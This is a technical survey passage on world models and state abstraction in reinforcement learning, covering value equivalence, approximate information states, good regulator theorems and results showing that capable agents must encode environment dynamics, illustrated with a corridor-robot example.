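A planner may not need correct probabilities even for the groups. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* in a state is the average total reward an agent gets by following it from there, with later rewards counting for less. A planner can calculate values by starting with any guess *v* and repeatedly replacing it with

new *v*(*s*) = average of [next reward + γ × *v*(next state)],

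where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. This step is called a *Bellman update*. Whatever the first guess, the results approach the policy's true values.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of guesses if both models give the same update for every pairing of policy and guess. In the corridor, the policies "always left" and "always right", together with ten independent guesses that depend only on position, are enough to fix how the robot moves between positions. They don't restrict what the model predicts about the lights. Fixing the lights as well would take 10,485,760 independent guesses.

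Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, weaken the requirement further, so that a model only has to give the right final value for each policy considered. Suppose a lift takes the robot to a room worth 4 points or a room worth 6, with equal probability. A model in which the lift always goes to a third room, worth 5, predicts something that never happens. Bisimulation would not allow this model, but proper value equivalence does because the value is right.

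If the value of every policy considered depends only on position, the model can also give the lights any behaviour, such as staying off for ever. This condition excludes policies that consult the lights. For example, the value of "move right only when light 3 is on" depends on what light 3 does, so a model in which the lights stay off would get it wrong. The robot can safely ignore such policies because some policy that looks only at position is as good as any.

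A planner may not know which policies it can ignore. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right values for every policy that never chooses at random, then any policy that is best in the model is also best in the real environment. Leaving out even one of these policies can break the guarantee, because that policy might be the only best one.

This mainly helps models with limited capacity. A small model trained to predict everything may use most of its capacity on the lights. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model that best fits the observed transitions may get the chosen updates wrong even when another model of the same size gets them all right. They compared the two kinds of training on a maze of four rooms, a game of catching a falling ball, and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and in the maze and the catching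 game their advantage was greatest when the model was small. The 2021 paper argues that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the games it plays, does something close to this.

### Summaries of history with a guaranteed loss

An agent that can't see the state has to summarise its history. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, call a summary an *information state* if, for each action, it is enough to calculate the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. The best plan based on such a summary is as good as the best based on the whole history. A belief state qualifies, but something simpler may too. Suppose a machine wears out in stages, and its owner can learn the stage only by stopping the machine to inspect it. To plan, the owner needs to remember only the stage at the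 last inspection and the time since then. The owner can keep track of both without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

An *approximate information state* meets both conditions with some error. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward and δ the largest error in the probabilities of the next summary, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a plan based on the summary loses at most

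2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best plan based on the full history.

In the corridor with glare, suppose the robot moves as intended 90% to 92% of the time, depending on the lights, and otherwise stays put. It ignores the lights and assumes 91%. Then ε is 0 and δ is 0.02. With γ at 0.9, the robot loses at most 1.8 points out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 198 points out of a possible 100, which guarantees nothing. The actual loss is zero in both cases, since moving right is still the best policy. Small errors don't add up in this corridor, but the bound also has to cover worlds in which they do.

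An agent can learn an approximate information state from data, without first modeling the hidden states, by training a network to reduce both errors. But the bound uses the largest errors over all possible histories, while training usually reduces average errors over the histories in the data. A summary that does well in training may therefore fail badly after a rare series of events. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar bound for agents that plan for the worst case without using probabilities.

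### What survives at a distance

All these abstractions depend on a particular set of rewards, policies or guesses. The researcher John Wentworth proposes a way to find abstractions that could serve many purposes. He compares the world to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Physical influences are local, so anything a distant observer learns about an object must pass through many layers in between, such as layers of air around a toaster.

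Each layer can pass on only what it received, so the mutual information between the object and a layer can't increase with the layer's distance from the object. Suppose each layer copies one bit and gets it wrong 1% of the time. After 100 layers, the copy matches the original 57% of the time and contains about 0.013 bits of information about it. After 500 layers, it matches almost exactly 50% of the time, as a random guess would.

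Mutual information can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. Wentworth proves that if two successive layers contain exactly the same information about the object, that information is a quantity that can be calculated from either layer and always has the same value in both. In a sealed box of gas, where the layers are successive moments, these quantities include the energy, the volume and the number of molecules. The details of individual collisions soon become useless for prediction, and a few quantities are enough to answer almost any question about the gas much later.

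Information can also survive if the layers agree more and more closely without ever agreeing exactly. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with a typical error of 1 millimetre in each, and throws the original away. They then repeat this with each new piece. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces, and their average length is typically within 1 millimetre of the original length. If they had cut only one new piece each round, the typical error would be 3.2 millimetres and still growing.

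The proof covers only exact conservation. It gives no precise account of the possible case in which information keeps leaking away ever more slowly. Wentworth suspects, but has not proved, that some kind of averaging is responsible whenever information survives only through ever closer agreement. He also makes a broader conjecture that most of the concepts people use summarize information that is relevant at a distance.

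The theorem doesn't guarantee that the summary is short. If the layers are successive states of the ring of 100 cells, 96 of the original 100 bits survive forever, because the rule is exact and loses only four. Starlight carries detailed information across many light-years. A short summary is enough only where noise or chaos destroys nearly all other information, as in the gas. The theorem also concerns what distant layers reveal about one object. It takes a further argument to show that one summary of that object is enough to predict everything far from it.

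### The smallest world an agent couldn't tell from its own

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how small a simulated world can be while still giving an agent inside it exactly the same experiences as the original. Their aim is to test AI agents efficiently in simulation before deployment. The title refers to the brain in a vat, a thought experiment in which a computer feeds a brain false sensory signals. Two world models are interchangeable for this purpose if no possible agent, however intelligent, could tell them apart.

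A model can be good enough for planning and still fail this standard. The robot can plan with a model in which the lights are always off, but it would notice if they really went dark. If each light is on or off at random at every step, the simulation still needs only 10 states, because it can draw a new pattern each time without storing the last one. If each light tends to stay as it is, the simulation has to store the state of every light, so it needs 10,485,760 states.

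Merging states by bisimulation always preserves the agent's experience but may not produce the smallest model. In Ay and Löhr's example, an observer who starts in state 1 gets readings that always look like tosses of a fair coin, so a model with one state could produce them. Bisimulation can merge only states 4 and 5, leaving four states. Rosas and colleagues give a test that can prove no smaller model exists, but they know of no general method for building the smallest one.

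There is an efficient method if the model may use negative probabilities. One state might then have a weight of −0.2 and another 1.2, as long as all the weights add up to 1. The model still gives the correct probabilities for the agent's outcomes, but nobody can run the simulation one state at a time, because a state can't occur with a negative probability. The states are also hard to interpret.

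Rosas and colleagues prove that among models whose states contain only information from the past, there is a unique smallest one, the *ε-transducer*. It groups together all histories that lead to the same forecasts under every series of future actions, much as predictive states do. Merging equivalent states in any of these models leads to the ε-transducer, so bisimulation no longer stops before reaching the smallest model. However, the ε-transducer can have many more states than a model without this restriction. The machine that switched between two hidden states with probability 0.1 can be simulated with only those two states. But its past readings can lead to infinitely many different forecasts, so its ε-transducer has infinitely many states. A tester would choose the two-state model to run a simulation with little computation, and the ε-transducer to find out what an agent could learn.

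### When the goal changes

Suppose the corridor has a twenty-first light, which is on whenever the door to a storeroom at position 1 is locked. As long as the robot's only goal is to spend time at position 10, this light is as irrelevant as the others, and the 10-state model is still exact.

Then someone asks the robot to fetch a box as quickly as possible. There is one box in the storeroom and another at position 10, which is always accessible. The robot is at position 3, and the storeroom door is locked half the time and doesn't change during the trip. A robot that uses the light takes 2 steps if the door is unlocked and 7 if it is locked, an average of 4.5. A robot that ignores the light does best by trying the storeroom first, which takes 2 steps if the door is unlocked and 11 if it is locked, an average of 6.5. The best first move is left when the light is off and right when it is on,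 but the old model treats these two cases as the same state, so no plan made with it can choose the best first move in both.

The model needs only 20 states to include the new light, but it is hard to know in advance that the light should be included. The robot's old job would not have revealed the omission, since the 10-state model gave the right value every time. If the robot could see the light only from position 9 and had stored only its position, it would also have to go back there to check it.

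Under value equivalence, each policy or guess added to the sets leaves fewer acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues show that with all policies and all guesses, only a perfect model qualifies. An agent that had to be ready for every possible goal therefore couldn't leave out any detail, since someone might, for example, reward the robot for standing at position 4 when lights 2, 5 and 9 are on.

Agents usually face a narrower range of goals. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees for tasks drawn from a given probability distribution. Such abstractions help more with common tasks than with rare ones. If one job in 1,000 involves the storeroom, a robot has a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 jobs without needing to track the door light.

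Wentworth's argument suggests which details to keep when future goals are unknown. If the lights flicker at random, their present pattern is gone at the next step, so remembering it can't help with any later prediction. The lock may stay as it is for hours, and the light reports it exactly. But many things last without ever mattering to the robot, such as the serial number on each bulb, and persistence alone can't separate these from the lock. (Which details no capable agent can do without belongs with competence.)

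## Competence: how much of a world model capable agents must have

A robot that must be ready for many jobs can leave much less out of its world model than a robot with a single job. Several theorems are meant to show how much an agent must model, given what it can do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains loosely defined, and its meaning differs among these theorems. A model of the dynamics, for example, may not specify the world's current state.

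### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together determine an outcome, just as the weather and a thermostat's response determine the temperature of a room. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome's entropy as low as possible, so the best thermostat is the one that makes the temperature most predictable.

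Suppose the weather is equally likely to be hot or cold. In hot weather, the thermostat always cools the room to 20°C. In cold weather, it heats the room to 20°C 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing, which leaves the room at 10°C. The outcome is 20°C with probability 0.85, and its entropy is 0.61 bits. If the thermostat always heated the room in cold weather, the entropy would fall to zero.

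The proof generalises this. If a regulator's responses to one state lead to two different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more likely. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. Several responses might produce that outcome, but the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

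Critics find this sense of "model" too weak. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that this kind of model can be a function that gives the same response to every state. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C in any weather, a thermostat that is permanently off counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy isn't always desirable, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F also counts as a good regulator. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He also objected that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the theorem can't show that good regulators find out what that state is.

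### When a regulator has to store a belief

Wentworth proves a stronger result about a regulator that receives its data in two parts. It sees the first part, stores something, and then sees the second part, which may determine what it is playing for. He shows that the regulator must store exactly its belief state, in some encoding, if

- it always makes the best decision its data allow,
- it stores no more information than it needs, and
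- for any two different beliefs, the second part of the data may present a choice that the two beliefs would settle differently.

The tiger game illustrates the last condition. Suppose an agent hears some reports about the tiger and only later learns the stakes. If it can gain 10 points or lose 100, it should open a door rather than walk away only if the door is more than 91% likely to be safe, so it should walk away at 85% and open the door at 97%. With other stakes, other pairs of probabilities would call for different choices. An agent that must be ready for any stakes therefore has to remember the probability itself or something equivalent, such as the exact lead of one side over the other in the reports. In the original game, where the stakes were fixed, a counter with five settings was enough.

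This theorem does concern the present state, but the agent's data limit how accurate its belief about that state can be. After a single report, an agent that meets all three conditions still has a 15% chance of being wrong about the tiger.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea that every good regulator has a model but lets an observer supply the model. A situation combines a state of the agent with a state of its surroundings, and the agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that the combined system never leaves. An observer can then treat the agent as believing that its surroundings are in one of the states paired with the agent's current state in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives readings, even if it can't fully observe its surroundings.

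The beliefs may be trivial, however. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change as evidence rules out suspects. The doorstop's belief is only that the world is somewhere in the acceptable set, which gives almost no information about the present. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that designers of a regulator should always start by building a model.

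### Inferring the dynamics from an agent's bets

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent agents could do without internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this can't be true of agents that achieve a wide enough range of goals. They assume that

- the world has finitely many states and its dynamics never change,
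- the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and
- the agent always sees the current state.

Suppose an agent could intervene only in its own ten cells of the 100-cell ring, and the other 90 followed the same rule. The ring would still fail the second condition, because many arrangements of those 90 cells could occur only at the start.

A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest series. An agent has *failure rate* δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth at most *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best strategy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a failure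 rate of 0.5 must succeed at least 40% of the time.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that when it tries to move right from position 3, it reaches position 4 with probability 0.7. Someone asks it to make ten such attempts, returning to position 3 each time. Its first action commits it to either at most *k* successes or more than *k*.

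| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

With ten attempts, a perfect agent bets on more than *k* successes when *k* is 6 or less, and on at most *k* when *k* is 7 or more. It would switch at this point only if the probability of moving right were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so someone who sees only the agent's choices can estimate that probability. With 100 attempts, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

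An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose either bet when *k* is 6 or 7, because the worse bet is then more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It still has to choose correctly when *k* is 5 or 8.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action takes the world from one given state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate whose error is at most

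√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.5 and the depth *n* is 101, the bound is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.99 would have to meet the bound of 0.07 if it kept to that rate up to a depth of 10,001. For rare events, the bound can be large relative to *P*. If *P* is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times *P*, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

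An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. To reach a given state at the next step, it only has to know which action is most likely to get it there. With two actions to choose from, it would make the same choice whether their success rates were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for such goals, its choices put no useful bounds on any of these probabilities.

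The theorem shows that the dynamics can be recovered from the agent's choices, but it assumes that the agent knows the present state. It also treats the agent as separate from the world, so it doesn't establish that an embedded agent could have a model of the dynamics or knowledge of the present state. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the agent's choices encode a model. The agent may not use this model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

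### How much competence the proof needs

A robot that could handle every goal in the corridor would need to encode how all the lights change. A small robot could do this only if the lights followed a rule with a short description.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue from the big world hypothesis that real agents are competent only in some parts of their environment. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal if it never chooses at random and decides from the goal and the current state alone. Small shortfalls can compound. If an agent has 95% of the best possible chance of success at each of 100 steps, and all of them must succeed, its overall chance is 0.6% of the best possible.

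This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose theorem assumes a failure rate only for goals up to a fixed depth. Their proof uses just *n* of the possible goals for each transition. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals of every depth tested. The estimates of the dynamics still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

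Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's grasp of one transition at a time. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ),

where δ is below 0.5. With *P* at 0.5 and *n* at 101, this gives 0.005 for a perfect agent and 0.037 for a failure rate of 0.1. However, the test compares the agent's answers with the true probability, so the examiner has to know that probability already. It can confirm that an agent has a transition right, but it can't reveal dynamics that nobody else knows.

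The bets can also be much simpler. "At most 7 of 10" and "more than 7 of 10" together cover 1,024 orders of success and failure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) replaces these bets with a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. When the robot's chance of moving right is 0.7, the probability of three successes in a row is 34%, of four in a row 24%, and of a single failure 30%. A perfect agent therefore bets on three successes over one failure, but on one failure over four successes. These two choices alone show that the chance of moving right is between 0.68 and 0.72.

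Many agents learn to estimate the total reward each action will bring. These estimates, called values, reveal more about an agent than its choices do. With only one goal, however, the same values may fit several different worlds, a problem known as value equivalence. For example, a lift that is equally likely to lead to a room worth 4 points or one worth 6 has the same value as a lift that always leads to a third room worth 5. If the three rooms are worth 1, 3 and 9 under a second goal, the first lift is worth 2 and the second is worth 9. An agent with correct values for both goals therefore has enough information to work out where the lift goes.

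In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove that in a finite world with random events, a suitable set of goals, one for each state, is enough to determine the dynamics. In a deterministic world, a single goal is usually enough. Exceptions arise when two states have the same value, such as two positions equally far from the exit of a maze.

They also found that trained agents can contain more of a world model than their tasks seem to require. They trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to certain positions, using only four goals, and extracted a model from its value estimates. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching chosen rotation speeds, which the original agent had never practised. This is evidence about what training produces in simple simulations, whereas the theorem concerns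 what correct values must contain.

### Agents that can't see the state

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random. Otherwise, it could choose its bet by tossing a coin. The two bets' chances of winning add up to 1, so it would win half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. Its failure rate would therefore be at most 0.5, even though its choices carried no information about its environment.

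Cifuentes proves that this is the only exception. If the failure rate is below 0.5, the agent has to favour whichever bet is much more likely to succeed. As before, the point at which its preference changes gives an estimate of the dynamics, but the error bound is weaker. With *P* at 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.4.

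He then proves that the same guarantee holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to it. This seems impossible, because such an agent may never find out which state it is in.

Suppose the corridor robot has no working sensors, and someone offers it the bets on moving right from position 3. It chooses a bet and then moves at random for ever. Eventually it will have tried to move right from position 3 ten times. The goal has no deadline, and wandering does not change the chance that each attempt succeeds, so no other strategy could do better. The robot needs knowledge only for its first decision, judging which bet is more likely to win.

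This robot can win its bet as often as any agent could without ever knowing that it has won. The goal refers to hidden states, so someone outside the corridor would have to count the successes. The robot's choices encode an accurate model of the dynamics, but it has no idea which position it is in, so even an agent that performs perfectly on these tasks can have such a model without knowing its state.

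The theorem doesn't explain how the robot came to choose well. Without useful observations, it could not have learned the probability from experience. Either its designer must have built in the right choices, or the robot must have found them by luck.

Cifuentes points out that his result depends on defining goals in terms of hidden states rather than observations. If goals referred to observations and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the dynamics, because it would get the same reading whatever it did. He leaves open which parts of the dynamics such goals would reveal when observations carry some information. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

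### The tasks decide which distinctions matter

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (March 2026) proves theorems for goals that do refer to observations. In each bet, the agent answers yes or no to a test of the kind used in predictive states, such as "if you go to position 1 and try the door, will it open?" The test's actions are then carried out, and the observations determine whether the agent wins.

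Nayebi measures *regret*, the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up, averaged over many histories and tests. If the correct bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one wins 20%, choosing the wrong bet has a regret of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. An agent that chooses the wrong bet with probability *w* therefore has a regret of 0.75*w*. If every bet in the evaluation is like this one, an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can choose wrongly no more than about 7% of the time. Bets close to 50–50 have little effect on regret, so an agent can do well without getting them right.

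This means that a robot needs memory to keep its regret low. Suppose the robot has seen the light that shows whether the storeroom is locked and is now back at position 3, where it can't see the light. The lock may have changed since then, so the door will open with probability 0.9 if the light was off and 0.1 if it was on. A robot that remembers the light can win its bet 90% of the time. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so it wins half the time on average, and its average regret is at least 0.44.

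Any robot with less regret on this pair of cases must remember something that depends on the light. But if no task involves the door, forgetting the light doesn't increase the robot's regret, and the theorem doesn't imply that the robot remembers it. The same is true of the serial numbers on the bulbs. Nayebi's theorems therefore connect each family of tasks to the distinctions that those tasks test, and they don't give a list of details that every capable agent must track.

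Even an agent that bets perfectly may reveal little about its predictions, because it bets yes whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that a whole set of yes-or-no bets can have this weakness. To recover the probabilities, an examiner can let the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent should choose the test when its probability is higher than the lottery's. If the examiner uses ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances, a perfect agent's choices determine the probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05.

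Agents that face the same tasks may also come to store the same things. Nayebi proves that if two agents have almost no regret and neither remembers more than the clear-cut bets require, they must draw the same distinctions between histories, though they may label them differently. This resembles the Platonic representation hypothesis about large neural networks. The proof guarantees agreement only about what the shared tasks test, so two agents could agree perfectly while both ignore the lock.

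Nayebi notes that different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations in all the tests, so low regret does not in general reveal the true dynamics. Low regret does not imply knowledge of the present state either. In the machine with two hidden states, whose sensor is right 80% of the time, a forecaster that uses Bayes' rule for every prediction can have zero regret. It has perfect predictive distinctions and complete knowledge of the dynamics, but even after an arbitrarily long run of identical readings, it would be only about 96% sure which state the machine is in.
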